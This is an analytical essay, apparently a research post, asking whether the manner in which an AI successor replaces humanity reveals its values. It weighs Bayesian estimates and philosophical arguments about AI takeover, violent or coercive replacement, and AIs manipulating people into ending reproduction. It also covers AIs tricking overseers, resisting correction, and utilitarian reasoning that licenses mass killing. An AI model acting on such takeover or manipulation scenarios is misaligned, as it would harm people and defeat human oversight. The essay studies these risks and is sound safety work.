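# What the manner of human replacement shows about an AI successor's values

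## The ways humans could be replaced and what each might reveal

An AI successor is an AI system, or a society of AI systems, that controls the long-run future in place of humans. Most discussion concerns whether this will happen and how to prevent it. A narrower question is whether the way humans are replaced is evidence about what the successor values, and so about how good a world it will make.

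Two AI successors could end up with exactly the same power after replacing humans in different ways. The first kills every human within a week. The second never harms anyone, and is left in sole control of the planet when the last few humans, who have no children and say they are content, die of old age. A thousand years later, both control the same number of stars with the same technology, and neither has any humans left to be kind or cruel to. Should we expect the second world to be better than the first?

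Some people already choose between possible AI successors partly by how each would replace humans. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes growing support for letting AIs succeed humanity, and notes that some supporters explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill humans for Earth's resources, and writes that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI did not want to do it by force. Whether this is a good test of a successor depends on what the use or avoidance of force reveals about its values.

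The familiar version of the contrast comes from physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), which sketches a dozen possible futures with advanced AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes "Conquerors" as a future in which AI takes control, decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them by a method they don't understand. In "Descendants", AIs replace humans but allow them a graceful exit. Every human gets an adorable robotic child who learns from its parents and adopts their values. A global one-child policy gradually shrinks the human population, and the last generation considers itself the most fortunate that ever lived.

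Tegmark then takes away most of this comfort by writing that, over the billions of years ahead, the two scenarios differ only in how the last humans fare. The robot children might be playing along, waiting until their parents have died happy before they start making paperclips. The paperclips come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's deliberately silly example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many of them as possible. The conquerors might build a civilization that humans would have thought worthy, or a pathetically banal one.

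Tegmark's argument doesn't show that "Descendants" and "Conquerors" differ only in how the last humans are treated. If they did, we could learn nothing about what came afterwards from the manner of replacement. An AI with almost any goals could charm its human parents, so "Descendants" can end in paperclips, but this doesn't show that it does so as often as "Conquerors".

### Five manners of replacement

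Tegmark's pair is also too coarse, since "Descendants" alone mixes three different processes. The one-child policy is coercion, while the robot children and the entertainment so absorbing that almost nobody bothers with a family are inducements. Tegmark adds that the policy may be redundant, because falling birthrates could be enough once AIs have ended poverty. This third process need not involve any pressure. Adding killing and accident makes five manners of replacement.

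A successor could have quite different motives for deliberately killing humans. Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes two in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (a takeover is when AI systems seize effectively all power against the wishes of humans). An AI might kill because killing makes the takeover more likely to succeed or the power easier to keep. Or it might actively want humans dead or altered past recognition, perhaps because humans were so prominent in its training that it developed preferences about them in particular.

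Coercion leaves people alive but denies them the choice of whether to be replaced. For example, if everyone were forcibly sterilised, no one would die early, but humans would be extinct in a little over a century.

A successor could kill humans without any hostility if its expanding industry boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for materials. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to how people treat ants, since hardly anyone spares the trivial amount of sugar that would keep the nearest anthill well fed. Greenblatt thinks this kind of indifference is the most likely cause of human extinction in an AI takeover. In the Redwood Research notes, he guesses that a takeover would lead to extinction about 25% of the time, with roughly 15 percentage points coming from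 industrial expansion, 5 from the takeover itself and 4 from an active wish to kill. The ordering is informative, even though the figures are guesses and he calls the notes "pretty low-effort".

The line between killing humans deliberately and killing them as a side effect is blurry, though. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* objects to Greenblatt that humans would fight back, so they would die passively and incidentally in few scenarios. A successor that began by ignoring humans would soon have to decide what to do about those attacking its factories. And a successor able to run an economy on that scale would almost certainly foresee that boiling the oceans would kill people.

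In an induced decline, people appear to stop having children voluntarily, but the successor has brought this about by persuading them, offering substitutes for family life, or controlling the resources that families need. *A gentle apocalypse*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how the substitutes might work. In its scenario, games and AI friends adapt to each person's desires until other humans, who have needs of their own, become tiresome company. People may still think they ought to have real babies, but they feel this about as strongly as a New Year's resolution to eat better. Anyone who still has qualms can ask an AI for a blog post arguing that a robot takeover isn't so bad.

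Unforced decline produces the same population chart without anyone arranging it. People have money, honest information and all the help with children they could want, and they still have too few children to replace themselves, generation after generation. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt excludes this from his definition of extinction, which does not count humans making an informed decision to cease when they could have persisted. That gives a rough test for telling the two declines apart, which is whether people knew what was happening and could have carried on if they had wanted to.

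The test is hard to apply, because people living through an induced decline might answer yes to both questions. One commenter on *A gentle apocalypse* asked whether the AIs had humans' best interests at heart and humans were just having too much fun to reproduce, or whether the AIs were trying to get rid of humanity. If they were, the commenter asked, why didn't they kill everyone as soon as they had serious weapons?

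The manner of replacement can also change over time. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two AI systems win a global war with the help of human allies and then make life pleasant for the survivors, many of whom fall in love with the AI companions that keep them placid. Once the economy no longer needs humans, the systems harvest the biosphere, humans included, as building material and fuel. An observer judging the systems before the harvest would have seen only a brutal war followed by kind treatment.

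### Wrongness and evidence

It is easy to confuse how wrong each of the five kinds of replacement is in itself with what it shows about the world that comes after. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) grades Tegmark's scenarios by their outcome from the human perspective, rating "Descendants" as "good" and "Conquerors" as "horrible". These grades measure what happens to humans and don't cover the billions of years that follow.

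How wrong an act is doesn't determine how much it reveals about a successor's values, and only the second matters when inferring those values from conduct. If every possible successor, from the best to the worst, would wipe out humanity, the killing would still be monstrous, but it wouldn't reveal which kind of successor had arrived. Suppose instead that bad successors tell the last humans some trivial lie and good ones never do. The lie would do almost no harm, but it would show that the successor was bad.

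All this assumes that a future without humans can be good, for instance because the successor's members have valuable experiences. If they have no experiences, treating the last humans gently may not make that future much better. The philosopher David Chalmers told Smithsonian Magazine that a takeover by unconscious robots would be "about as disastrous and bleak a scenario as one could imagine", and Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten essay, thinks that erasing consciousness from the universe might be a total loss. For anyone who holds that only a human future has value, every successor's world is worthless, so the manner of replacement can't help predict how good that world will be.

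### Ends and restraint

A successor's "values" also include both its ends and its restraint. Its ends are what it would do with the resources of the future if nothing stopped it. They are good if pursuing them would produce a valuable future by broadly shared moral standards, even if humans would not have chosen it. Its restraint is a disposition not to kill, coerce or rob others even when doing so would serve its ends. A successor can have good ends, restraint, both or neither, which gives four types.

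| | Restraint present | Restraint absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Good ends** | Lets humans live out their lives, then builds a valuable world | Kills or coerces humans if that helps, then builds a valuable world |
| **Bad ends** | Lets humans live out their lives, then builds a worthless or terrible world | Kills or coerces humans if that helps, then builds a worthless or terrible world |

All four cells are coherent. The top left is "Descendants" if it turns out as the last humans hope, and the top right is conquerors with a worthy civilization. The bottom right is the ordinary paperclip maximiser. The bottom left is odd, but a society of paperclip makers that scrupulously obeys its laws would fit there.

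Kind motives do not determine which row a system belongs in either. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* describes a superintelligence that concludes, out of benevolence, that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet. It reasons that humans cannot see this because they are biased in favour of existing. Such a system might end humanity gently. But unless it is right about existence, it would still belong in the bottom row, because it would deliberately leave humanity's place empty.

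Humans can observe a successor's conduct, which is direct evidence about its restraint (the columns). A successor that kills people for convenience lacks restraint. Sparing them is weaker evidence that it has restraint, because a successor with nothing to gain by killing hasn't shown that it would hold back if it did. Conduct is evidence about a successor's ends (the rows) only if ends and restraint are correlated. If there were a hundred possible successors, twenty-five in each cell, and only those in the right-hand column killed, learning that the actual successor killed everyone would rule out fifty of them. Twenty-five of the remaining fifty would have good ends, the same proportion as before. The killing is bad news about the future only if successors with good ends are more likely to have restraint than those with bad ends.

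### How strongly conduct counts

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed conduct is if the successor has bad goals than if it has good ones.

Suppose a successor is equally likely to have good or bad values, and that bad successors kill humanity 50% of the time and good ones 5% of the time, counting deaths caused as a side effect. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. If the successor kills humanity, the likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, so bad values are now ten times as likely as good ones, with a probability of about 91%. If it does not, the likelihood ratio in favor of good values is only 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9, which gives them a probability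 of about 66%.

Under the same assumptions, violence is strong evidence of bad values because good successors seldom kill everyone, but peace is only weak evidence of good values because bad successors in the example refrain half the time. A bad successor might refrain because killing everyone could be risky or not worth the trouble. It is harder to think of reasons for a good successor to kill everyone. The rule itself doesn't guarantee this asymmetry. If bad successors killed 95% of the time instead of 50%, both ratios would be 19 to 1, and peace would be as strong evidence of good values as violence is of bad ones.

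The two effects also have to balance on average. Under the original numbers, a killing happens in 27.5% of cases and changes the probability a lot, while the other 72.5% change it a little in the opposite direction. Someone who expects peace most of the time therefore can't be as reassured by peace as they would be alarmed by violence.

But "did not kill" is a crude category, since it covers both forced sterilisation and patient waiting. Suppose bad successors kill in 50% of cases, coerce humans or induce their decline in 30%, and leave them alone in 20%, while for good successors the figures are 5%, 5% and 90%. Coercion or inducement then favours bad values by 6 to 1. A decline that the successor played no part in favours good values by 4.5 to 1, more than twice the ratio for "did not kill". An observer can use that ratio only if they know that the successor played no part in the decline.

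## The case that killing or coercing humans points to bad values

Alexander first supposes that AI successors are conscious, exist as distinct individuals, and care about art and philosophy, which is nearly everything else he could ask of them. Something about replacement still bothers him, and he tries to work out what it is by imagining an alien fleet on its way to kill humanity. The aliens are far more advanced than humans and presumably have hopes and dreams too, but humans might still beat them with a trick from science fiction, such as a microbe or a computer virus. He asks whether humans should use it.

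Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander doubts that siding with humans is prejudice, and asks whether it would have been racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks the basic rights to life, liberty and property come first, and that aliens who want to kill humanity are "not as superior to us as they think".

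This could be a claim only about how wrong the killing would be, or it could mean that willing killers lack something a worthy successor would have. Alexander comes closest to the second claim at the end of the essay, where he writes that making a successor species we can be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we can trust with humanity's fate. If so, a successor without restraint probably lacks good ends as well, because both come from the same source.

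His own comparison is in tension with this, though. English colonists and their descendants killed Native Americans and took their land, but they also founded universities and orchestras. Anyone who infers the quality of the future from the killing has to explain what the killer lacks and why the future depends on it.

### Niceness

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that an AI that kills humans lacks niceness. (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser.) A nice agent gives some weight to what other agents want because they want it. Carlsmith's example comes from an interview in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens. The aliens want a very different society from the one Fridman wants, including something like factory farming. Yudkowsky granted that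 Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter them all as he escaped, and Fridman eventually agreed. He could get away with it, and the aliens' goals conflict with his, but he gives some weight to their wish not to die.

Besides not killing others, niceness in Carlsmith's sense includes helping them on their own terms when this requires little sacrifice, treating them with respect, and not enslaving or oppressing them. A nice agent doesn't have to adopt their goals, and it can still stop sadists from getting what they want.

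Killing everyone is strong evidence against niceness because hardly any human wish is stronger or more widespread than the wish not to be killed. A successor that gave human wishes even slight weight would spare people if that required a small enough sacrifice. The smaller the sacrifice required, the less weight a successor that killed everyone can have given their wishes. Coercion is more ambiguous. A successor that sterilises everyone and then looks after them devotedly into old age may be a little nice, since it overrides one very important wish but devotes resources to many others.

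But niceness doesn't guarantee a good future either. Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, cooperative and meticulously law-abiding humans who mainly want to spend their own money on making paperclips. They are unusually productive, so they become the most powerful group on Earth without cheating or hurting anyone. Everyone else keeps an ample share of resources to use as they please, but most of the reachable galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, though a very different disaster from a massacre. He also notes that a utilitarian with enough power might kill everyone to make room for something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

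We therefore learn little about a killer's ends just from knowing that it isn't nice. This matters much more if the future will contain a great many minds at the successor's mercy, because their lives will depend on whether it cares what they want.

### Who deserves to be handed the universe

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in 2018 which unaligned AIs humans should be willing to hand the universe to. He uses "unaligned" for AIs that aren't trying to do what humans want. He calls an unaligned AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI.

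Christiano starts from the golden rule. He wants to help people who can offer him nothing in return, largely because he would want their help if their positions were reversed, and he has similar intuitions about aliens. He then describes what he admits is a crazy way to make a successor. Humans simulate an Earth and wait for evolution to produce an intelligent civilisation. When that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, they show it the real world and hand over control. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and gain someone else's, which seems better for everyone than running a 10% risk of extinction.

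But mean civilisations would accept the worlds they were offered and never give up their own, so Christiano adds a test. Before letting the simulated civilisation out, its makers check whether it would itself hand control to simulated aliens rather than risk extinction. It must also be selective about which aliens it would hand control to, because giving power to a civilisation that would pass it on to anyone amounts to picking a successor at random.

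One test of how a successor would use power over minds that cannot defend themselves is whether it would give the universe away. An AI that kills its makers to take control has more or less shown how it would use that power. The test is far harder to pass than one that only rules out killing, because many successors that would never hurt a human might still refuse to give the universe away.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee good ends, though. Christiano expects good ends mostly because of similarity. He thinks a civilisation with the same sort of evolution and history as ours is particularly likely to do something worthwhile with the universe, and the test is there to make the exchange fair. An AI produced by a training run doesn't share that history, so the argument depends more on whether the AI is nice than it does in his thought experiment.

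Christiano doubts that sympathy is a good guide to which AIs would use the universe well. Optimists tend to think of AIs as children who will spread through the universe making their own strange art. He thinks it is just as accurate to compare them to corporations, though he adds that neither comparison is remotely accurate. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading from star to star in pursuit of some odd descendant of profit. Such a company wouldn't hate anyone, but it would be pleasant to humans only as long as that served its goal.

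He also warns that developers will be able to optimise AIs to seem sympathetic, so the PepsiCo-like one might come across as more human than humans do. This is another reason to treat kindness as weaker evidence of good values than killing is of bad ones.

### From humans to every weaker mind

The full argument runs from the last humans to the rest of the future:

1. The successor kills or coerces humans, although it knows they don't want this and could have avoided it cheaply.
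2. It therefore gives little or no weight to what humans want.
3. The likeliest explanation is that it gives little weight to what any weaker mind wants.
4. Most minds in its future will be weaker than it is, including those it builds to do its work and any it meets among the stars.
5. It will treat them as it treated humans, as material to use or clear away.
6. Its future will therefore probably contain a great deal of suffering, or very little of value.

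Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a parable to illustrate what an AI successor could do to other minds it meets. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the book's website, an AI burns every human for fuel, then the biosphere, and pulls the hydrogen out of the sun. It spreads at close to the speed of light, rips apart other stars, including those that young alien civilisations orbit, and burns the aliens too. It spends the resources of all those galaxies on elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch. It kills the aliens for the same reason it killed the humans, because they have resources it can use.

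The same page describes killing everyone who gets in the way of one's vision as "supervillain behavior", unlike the conduct of people who care deeply about the long-term future. That is close to step 3. But Yudkowsky and Soares already expect a superintelligence built in haste to kill humans and ruin the future, so seeing one kill humans would barely change their view of what it would do with the future. The argument is more useful to someone who is unsure what the successor wants.

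In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) warn that a successor might create minds that suffer, which they call suffering subroutines. Pain seems to have evolved because it helps to guide behaviour, and its presence across the vertebrates suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that needed worker robots or disembodied helpers might build them to feel pain if that made them work best. Human empathy evolved for reasons that might not apply to a single superintelligence with no rivals or partners. Without concern for its workers, it could create vast populations that sometimes suffer, because it would have a reason to create them and no reason to stop.

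How bad this would be depends on what suffering requires. An indifferent successor would produce a lot of suffering by accident if very simple algorithms can suffer, but it might produce little if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as Metzinger has suggested.

A successor that cares about nobody's welfare might not produce much happiness by accident either. Greenblatt expects the vast majority of moral value to come from agents deliberately trying to create it, and only a tiny fraction of computation to go to ordinary economic production. He also thinks that even when two agents both want to create good experiences, one could get at least a hundred times more good out of the same computing power than the other, judged by the first agent's standards. If he is right, such a successor would leave most of the possible value uncreated, even if its workers never suffered.

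### Putting numbers on the loss

In a discussion under Matthew Barnett's *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), a question posted to a forum for effective altruists (EA is effective altruism, and x-risk is existential risk), Greenblatt roughly estimated how much of the universe's value under human control would remain under different successors. He would expect 50 to 90% if aliens inherited the universe, and 10 to 30% if AIs that had taken over did. His estimate for aliens is below 100% mostly because he is uncertain about their values, for example how often they turn out sadistic or without empathy. He would also be pretty happy with dogs as successors, provided someone first made them as intelligent as humans in a reasonable way.

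Greenblatt stresses that the lower figure applies only if the AIs take over. Humans will presumably try to give AIs desirable motives, and a successful takeover is strong evidence that they failed. He expects to think better of smart AIs with long-term goals that don't take over, or aren't quite able to. To show how training could go wrong, he imagines an AI that spends the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality text. Its developers then select it aggressively for results, which rewards it for tricking its overseers. He says this is somewhat worse than what he expects in the median case.

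The evidence here is that the AIs seized power, which they could do without killing anyone. In the exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt defines a takeover as an autonomous coup or revolution that breaks the law or subverts the normal ways of transferring power. His later Redwood Research notes exclude power that AIs acquire by trading with humans and mostly keeping their side of the deal. His 10 to 30% figure is therefore an average over takeovers that end in extinction and those that don't.

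We can roughly estimate how much human extinction could add to the loss from an AI takeover. The middle of his range is 20%, and he later guessed that a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction. If the futures that follow extinction were worth nothing, the others would have to be worth about 27% to give that average. If extinction made no difference, both kinds would be worth 20%. In both cases, most of the value expected under human control is lost even if the AIs seize power without killing everyone.

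Tom Davidson's *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025) treats an AI takeover mostly as a sign that developers failed to instil norms such as not lying, and only partly as evidence about the AI's other values.

Greenblatt has also written that making a takeover less violent doesn't clearly matter for the long-run future. This is compatible with violence being evidence of bad values. If humans negotiate well enough that an AI has no need to kill them, they change its behavior but not its values. This saves a great many lives, but it also removes evidence about what the AI will do later.

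Barnett finds it bizarre to prefer aliens to AIs. AIs learn from human data, and humans will care a lot about aligning them, at least at first, whereas nothing comparable would push aliens towards our values. He thinks this is a bit like preferring aliens to our own genetically engineered descendants. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett argues further that an AI trained on human writing will absorb many human concepts of what is valuable, and that these will probably shape its preferences, even if the match is imperfect. He adds that if the AI is conscious, it may well care about conscious experience too, as humans and other animals do.

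Barnett also denies that takeover is strong evidence of bad values. In the 2023 exchange, he asks whether Europe "took over" the world in the age of imperialism, and whether politicians as a class have done so now. He thinks an AI takeover is almost inevitable and not inherently bad under some definitions, and bad but unlikely under others. He also doesn't accept that AIs have much more incentive to deceive than other minds do. He argues that humans would often say one thing about how they would behave as world dictator and do another if they got the job.

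His estimates are surprisingly low for someone making this case. He gives aligned AIs built tomorrow 100% of the value, aligned AIs built in a century 50%, unaligned AIs built tomorrow 15%, and unaligned AIs built in a century 25%. He says he hasn't thought much about the exact numbers. The 15% falls within Greenblatt's range for AIs that take over, and Greenblatt wondered whether the two of them disagreed only slightly, and only about the numbers.

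The scales aren't quite the same, however. Barnett gives a lot of weight to people alive now and to their communities and relationships. Much of this will be gone in a century, so he counts delay as a large loss. His *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) similarly bases the case for faster AI largely on benefits to people alive today. His 15% also covers unaligned AIs whether or not they seize power.

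The larger disagreement may be about aliens. If Barnett thinks AIs will be closer to us than aliens and still gives unaligned AIs only 15%, he presumably wouldn't give aliens anything like 50 to 90%. Greenblatt has a reason to rate aliens higher, since they are in roughly our position and we should be fairly willing to swap places with them. This is Christiano's golden rule again, which Greenblatt thinks applies less well to AIs.

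### Does disregard for humans extend to others?

Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument, because people constantly disregard one group while caring about another. In the 2024 essay, Barnett points out that humans seem to bring other conscious beings into existence mostly to use them, for instance as meat. An alien who visited a slaughterhouse and applied the six steps to humans would conclude that a future under human control must be terrible. Some people would accept that conclusion, but anyone who rejects it needs to explain why the same reasoning works better on AIs.

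Greenblatt suggests that one reason for optimism about humans is that their preferences will change a great deal as they reflect and get advice from much smarter minds. He adds that not everyone has to end up caring about using vast amounts of computation for good. If 10% of people, weighted by wealth, care about this and the rest want land on Earth or the coolest-looking stars, the 10% could buy most of the computation fairly cheaply. A society of AIs might also contain such a minority. But if its kinder members couldn't protect the last humans when doing so took few resources, it is hard to be confident that they would have much influence over how the galaxies are used.

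How far the disregard extends also depends on why the successor killed. If it feared that humans would build a rival superintelligence, it would have a reason to kill other potential rivals, but not to mistreat harmless minds of its own making. If training had left it with a peculiar preference about humans, the killing might tell us even less about how it would treat anyone else. But if it knowingly boiled the oceans because it had no use for the people living beside them, its reason for killing would apply equally to any other mind in the way. Killing out of indifference may therefore be the worst sign for other minds, even though it is the least hostile kind.

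Step 4 is also open to doubt. A society of AIs could be cruel to humans and still fill the universe with good lives, because it might consist mostly of citizens who have rights and treat one another well, with few outsiders to mistreat.

Coercion can even be a sign of good values. Carlsmith thinks that preventing serious harm can justify crossing boundaries we should otherwise respect, and he expects this problem to arise in practice once people can make digital minds suffer on their home computers. A successor that forcibly stopped them would be coercing humans out of concern for weaker minds. An observer therefore has to know why a successor coerced humans before drawing any conclusion about its values.

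A successor could also treat the last humans well and still have bad values. Sotala and Gloor list anthropocentrism among the routes to large-scale suffering, because a superintelligence that cared only about humans might be indifferent to every other mind, including its own subroutines.

None of this refutes the argument if the claim is only that successors that kill humans are more likely to disregard weaker minds than successors that spare humans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of successors that kill humans disregard weaker minds generally, compared with 40% of those that spare humans. Killing humans would then be a bad sign for every other mind in the future, although one killer in five would still treat them well. Researchers can partly test whether AI systems differ in this way by training a model to have one harmful trait and checking whether it develops others.

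## The case that violence says little about what a successor would build

The argument that a violent successor would build a bad future assumes that the successor kills because of what it wants. But it might kill because nothing in its character rules out force, whatever future it wants, or because it was in a situation where almost anyone would have fought. Either explanation alone would make killing more common among successors with good goals.

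### Seizing power as a failure of restraint

In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Davidson starts by comparing an AI that takes over the world with a human who uses AI to do it. He expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human, because developers reward AIs for being kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness. But he is much less sure about AI values than human ones, because most people like happiness, games, love and friendship, while an AI might care about something that seems completely alien. He therefore draws two curves showing how good each kind of agent's values might be, and the AI curve has a better average but is much wider.

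He then adds a line marking how bad an agent's values must be for it to seize power. After a takeover, only the part of the curve beyond that line matters, and a wider curve extends further into the bad end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only agents scoring below −2 seize power, about 2% of humans and 16% of AIs would do so. Those humans would average −2.4 and those AIs −3.6, even though the average AI has better values than the average human.

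Davidson argues that whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on its drive to cooperate and to respect law, property and freedom, and only somewhat on its long-term goals. He therefore calls the earlier line, which would make a takeover terrible news about the successor's ends, "not quite the right way to think about it". He writes that "All consequentialists want to take over!", because a consequentialist judges actions only by their results, and nearly any result is easier to achieve with all the power.

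On this view, a takeover mainly shows that developers failed to make the AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown. They probably also did worse than they hoped at giving it good goals. But corrigibility might be difficult for reasons that don't affect goals. Some researchers believe, for instance, that it is an unnatural trait for any capable agent. Davidson concludes that a takeover is strong evidence that the AI is uncooperative but "only a moderate update" towards worse values.

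How moderate this evidence is depends on why training failed. In the comments on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, one reader objects that if alignment is hard, AIs are both more likely to take over and likely to have worse values when they do. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, training has a 10% chance of failing to instil restraint and a 20% chance of failing to instil good ends. If it is hard, those chances are 60% and 70%. Suppose also that the two failures are independent at each level of difficulty, and that every AI without restraint takes over. A takeover then raises the probability of bad ends from 45% to 63%, a likelihood ratio of about 2, because six in seven takeovers happen when alignment is hard. "Moderate" seems fair, but the ratio would be higher if hard alignment made both failures nearly certain.

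Davidson also worries that much of future AIs' training may consist of tasks in automated environments, which reward drives such as making progress minute by minute and avoiding anything not strictly necessary for the task. He thinks an AI with these drives would be more likely to use the future for something humans would find mostly worthless. But he expects some of its training in kindness to survive, so he expects it to create a lot of value as well as waste a lot.

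The argument so far concerns seizing power, and killing everyone is a further step. Nearly every account of a good future gives some weight to the people alive when it begins, so killing them destroys something a successor with good ends would value, whereas a takeover needn't. Such a successor, if it had no restraint, might seize power without hesitation and still need a reason to kill. We should therefore learn more about a successor's ends from killing than from a takeover, unless it thinks far more than eight billion lives are at stake.

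### Good ends that call for killing

Classical utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, regardless of who is happy. The powerful utilitarian in Carlsmith's essay might therefore kill everyone to turn their atoms into hedonium, a hypothetical substance that produces as much pleasure as possible.

In *The World Destruction Argument*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019) begins with a familiar objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. The objection is that a negative utilitarian who could painlessly kill everyone ought to do it. Philosophers who make this objection often prefer classical utilitarianism, but Knutsson argues that their own theory is at least as vulnerable.

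In a thought experiment called "Suboptimal Earth", someone can kill all humans and replace them with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines. Classical utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right if it raised total future well-being, even slightly. In "Suboptimal Paradise", the victims live in a world without suffering, and the theory still implies that killing them would be right if their replacements would have slightly more well-being in total.

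Knutsson suggests several reasons why an AI with roughly utilitarian values might kill humans. It might concentrate on the rest of the universe and use up the resources that humans need to live. It might use humans as raw material or fuel, perhaps to colonise space faster. Or it might kill them to stop them from interfering with its plans. A paperclip maximiser could have all of these motives too, so someone who saw only the killing could not tell whether the AI would go on to fill the galaxies with happy minds or with paperclips.

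Less extreme theories can also permit killing everyone. Carlsmith notes that this is true of threshold deontology, which forbids killing unless the stakes are high enough. Suppose the threshold is a million lives gained for every person killed. Killing eight billion people would then have to make room for eight million billion extra lives. Carlsmith cites an estimate of roughly twenty billion reachable galaxies, so 400,000 extra lives in each would be enough. But lives the successor could have created without killing anyone don't count towards the threshold, and it could settle nearly all of those galaxies while leaving humans alone.

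### Would such a killer really have good ends?

A utilitarian successor also has reasons not to kill. Knutsson points out that compromising with others makes an agent more likely to achieve at least its most important goals. Using an AI to kill everyone could also go wrong and prevent vast amounts of happiness, so he thinks a careful, peaceful approach may well be best by utilitarian standards. These reasons for caution get weaker as a successor becomes more powerful and more confident in its plans, and Knutsson accepts that an agent could eventually be confident enough for killing to be the best option.

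Some utilitarians would reply that people get better results by following firm moral rules than by calculating the consequences of each act, so a good utilitarian would develop a character that made mass killing unthinkable. Knutsson finds this unconvincing. The killing would still be right by the theory's own standard, and the best rules for most people may not be the best for a dictator, who might do more good by being prepared to kill in special circumstances. If utilitarians should ever stop following rules and calculate, they should do it when the stakes are enormous, as they would be for a successor choosing what to do with the galaxies.

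Moral uncertainty is a more promising reason for restraint, but it protects humans only if the successor handles it in the right way. A wise successor would doubt its own moral theory, and it could always kill people later but might never be able to bring them back. Suppose it is 70% confident in utilitarianism and 30% confident that killing innocent people is forbidden. If it gives each view influence in proportion to its probability, as if the views were parties in a parliament, the second party should easily secure human survival in exchange for concessions elsewhere. But if it weights the stakes under each theory by that theory's probability, trillions of happy minds could outweigh everything else even if it had only 1% confidence in utilitarianism.

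Another reply is that the utilitarian leaves something valuable out of its total. Preston-Roedder's *A Better World* discusses Thomas Nagel's argument that having rights is a desirable moral status, so we would all be better off if we had them. Nagel takes this as a reason to believe that we do have them, which is a surprising step, but the idea of a valuable status matters here even without it. The happy minds that replaced humans would have no more protection than humans had. If the successor learned to build slightly happier minds, the existing ones would be the victims in "Suboptimal Paradise". Many people would think worse of a world whose inhabitants were all disposable in this way, however pleasant their lives were.

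Some would say that any agent willing to kill everyone to replace them with happier beings has the wrong ends. This is plausible if it plans to fill the universe with hedonium, a uniform mass of pleasure. Carlsmith hopes for joy, understanding, beauty and love, and hedonium lacks most of these. A classical utilitarian would also accept a great deal more suffering for an even larger increase in happiness, which Knutsson finds especially objectionable. If these futures are bad by broadly shared standards, the killing was evidence that a bad future would follow.

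But a utilitarian could want something much richer. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagines successors that are wiser than humans, better at living in peace, more innovative, and full of appetite for life. Tännsjö thinks humans should step aside for such beings, though as far as Knutsson knows, he hasn't defended killing anyone to make room for them. If an AI killed everyone and then built the world Tännsjö describes, we could condemn how that world came about, but it would be odd to deny that it was good.

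The utilitarian case therefore shows that good ends and mass killing are compatible, but it doesn't show that they often go together. Most people who hope for a happy future are horrified by the idea of killing everyone to get it. An AI that learned its ends from them would probably have picked up some of that horror. To show that good successors would often kill, we need a reason for killing that applies to agents with ordinary moral views.

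### Wars that both sides would rather avoid

Political scientists have long asked why reasonable leaders fight wars that leave everyone worse off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war is destructive. Whatever the fighting settles, both sides would have done better to agree on the same result beforehand and keep what the war destroyed, so the problem is to explain why they sometimes can't reach such an agreement.

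His simplest example has two sides dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each side $20 and give each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side. Both would prefer any split between $31 for one and $69 for the other, in either direction. More generally, if side A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides fractions c_A and c_B of the prize, both prefer peace whenever

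p − c_A < A's share < p + c_B

Such bargains exist even when one side is much stronger. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of defeating humans, and its losses from war would equal 5% of the prize, while humans' losses would equal 20%. The AI would prefer any deal that gave it more than 85%, and humans would rather accept even a tiny share than fight. Humans could therefore keep up to 15% without a war. This calculation includes how much each side wants the prize relative to its losses from fighting, but not whether it would put the prize to good use.

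Fearon's first explanation for why sides fight when a bargain always exists is that they have private information and reasons to lie about it. If each side in the $100 example is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy both. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each can get a better deal by bluffing or a military advantage by keeping secrets.

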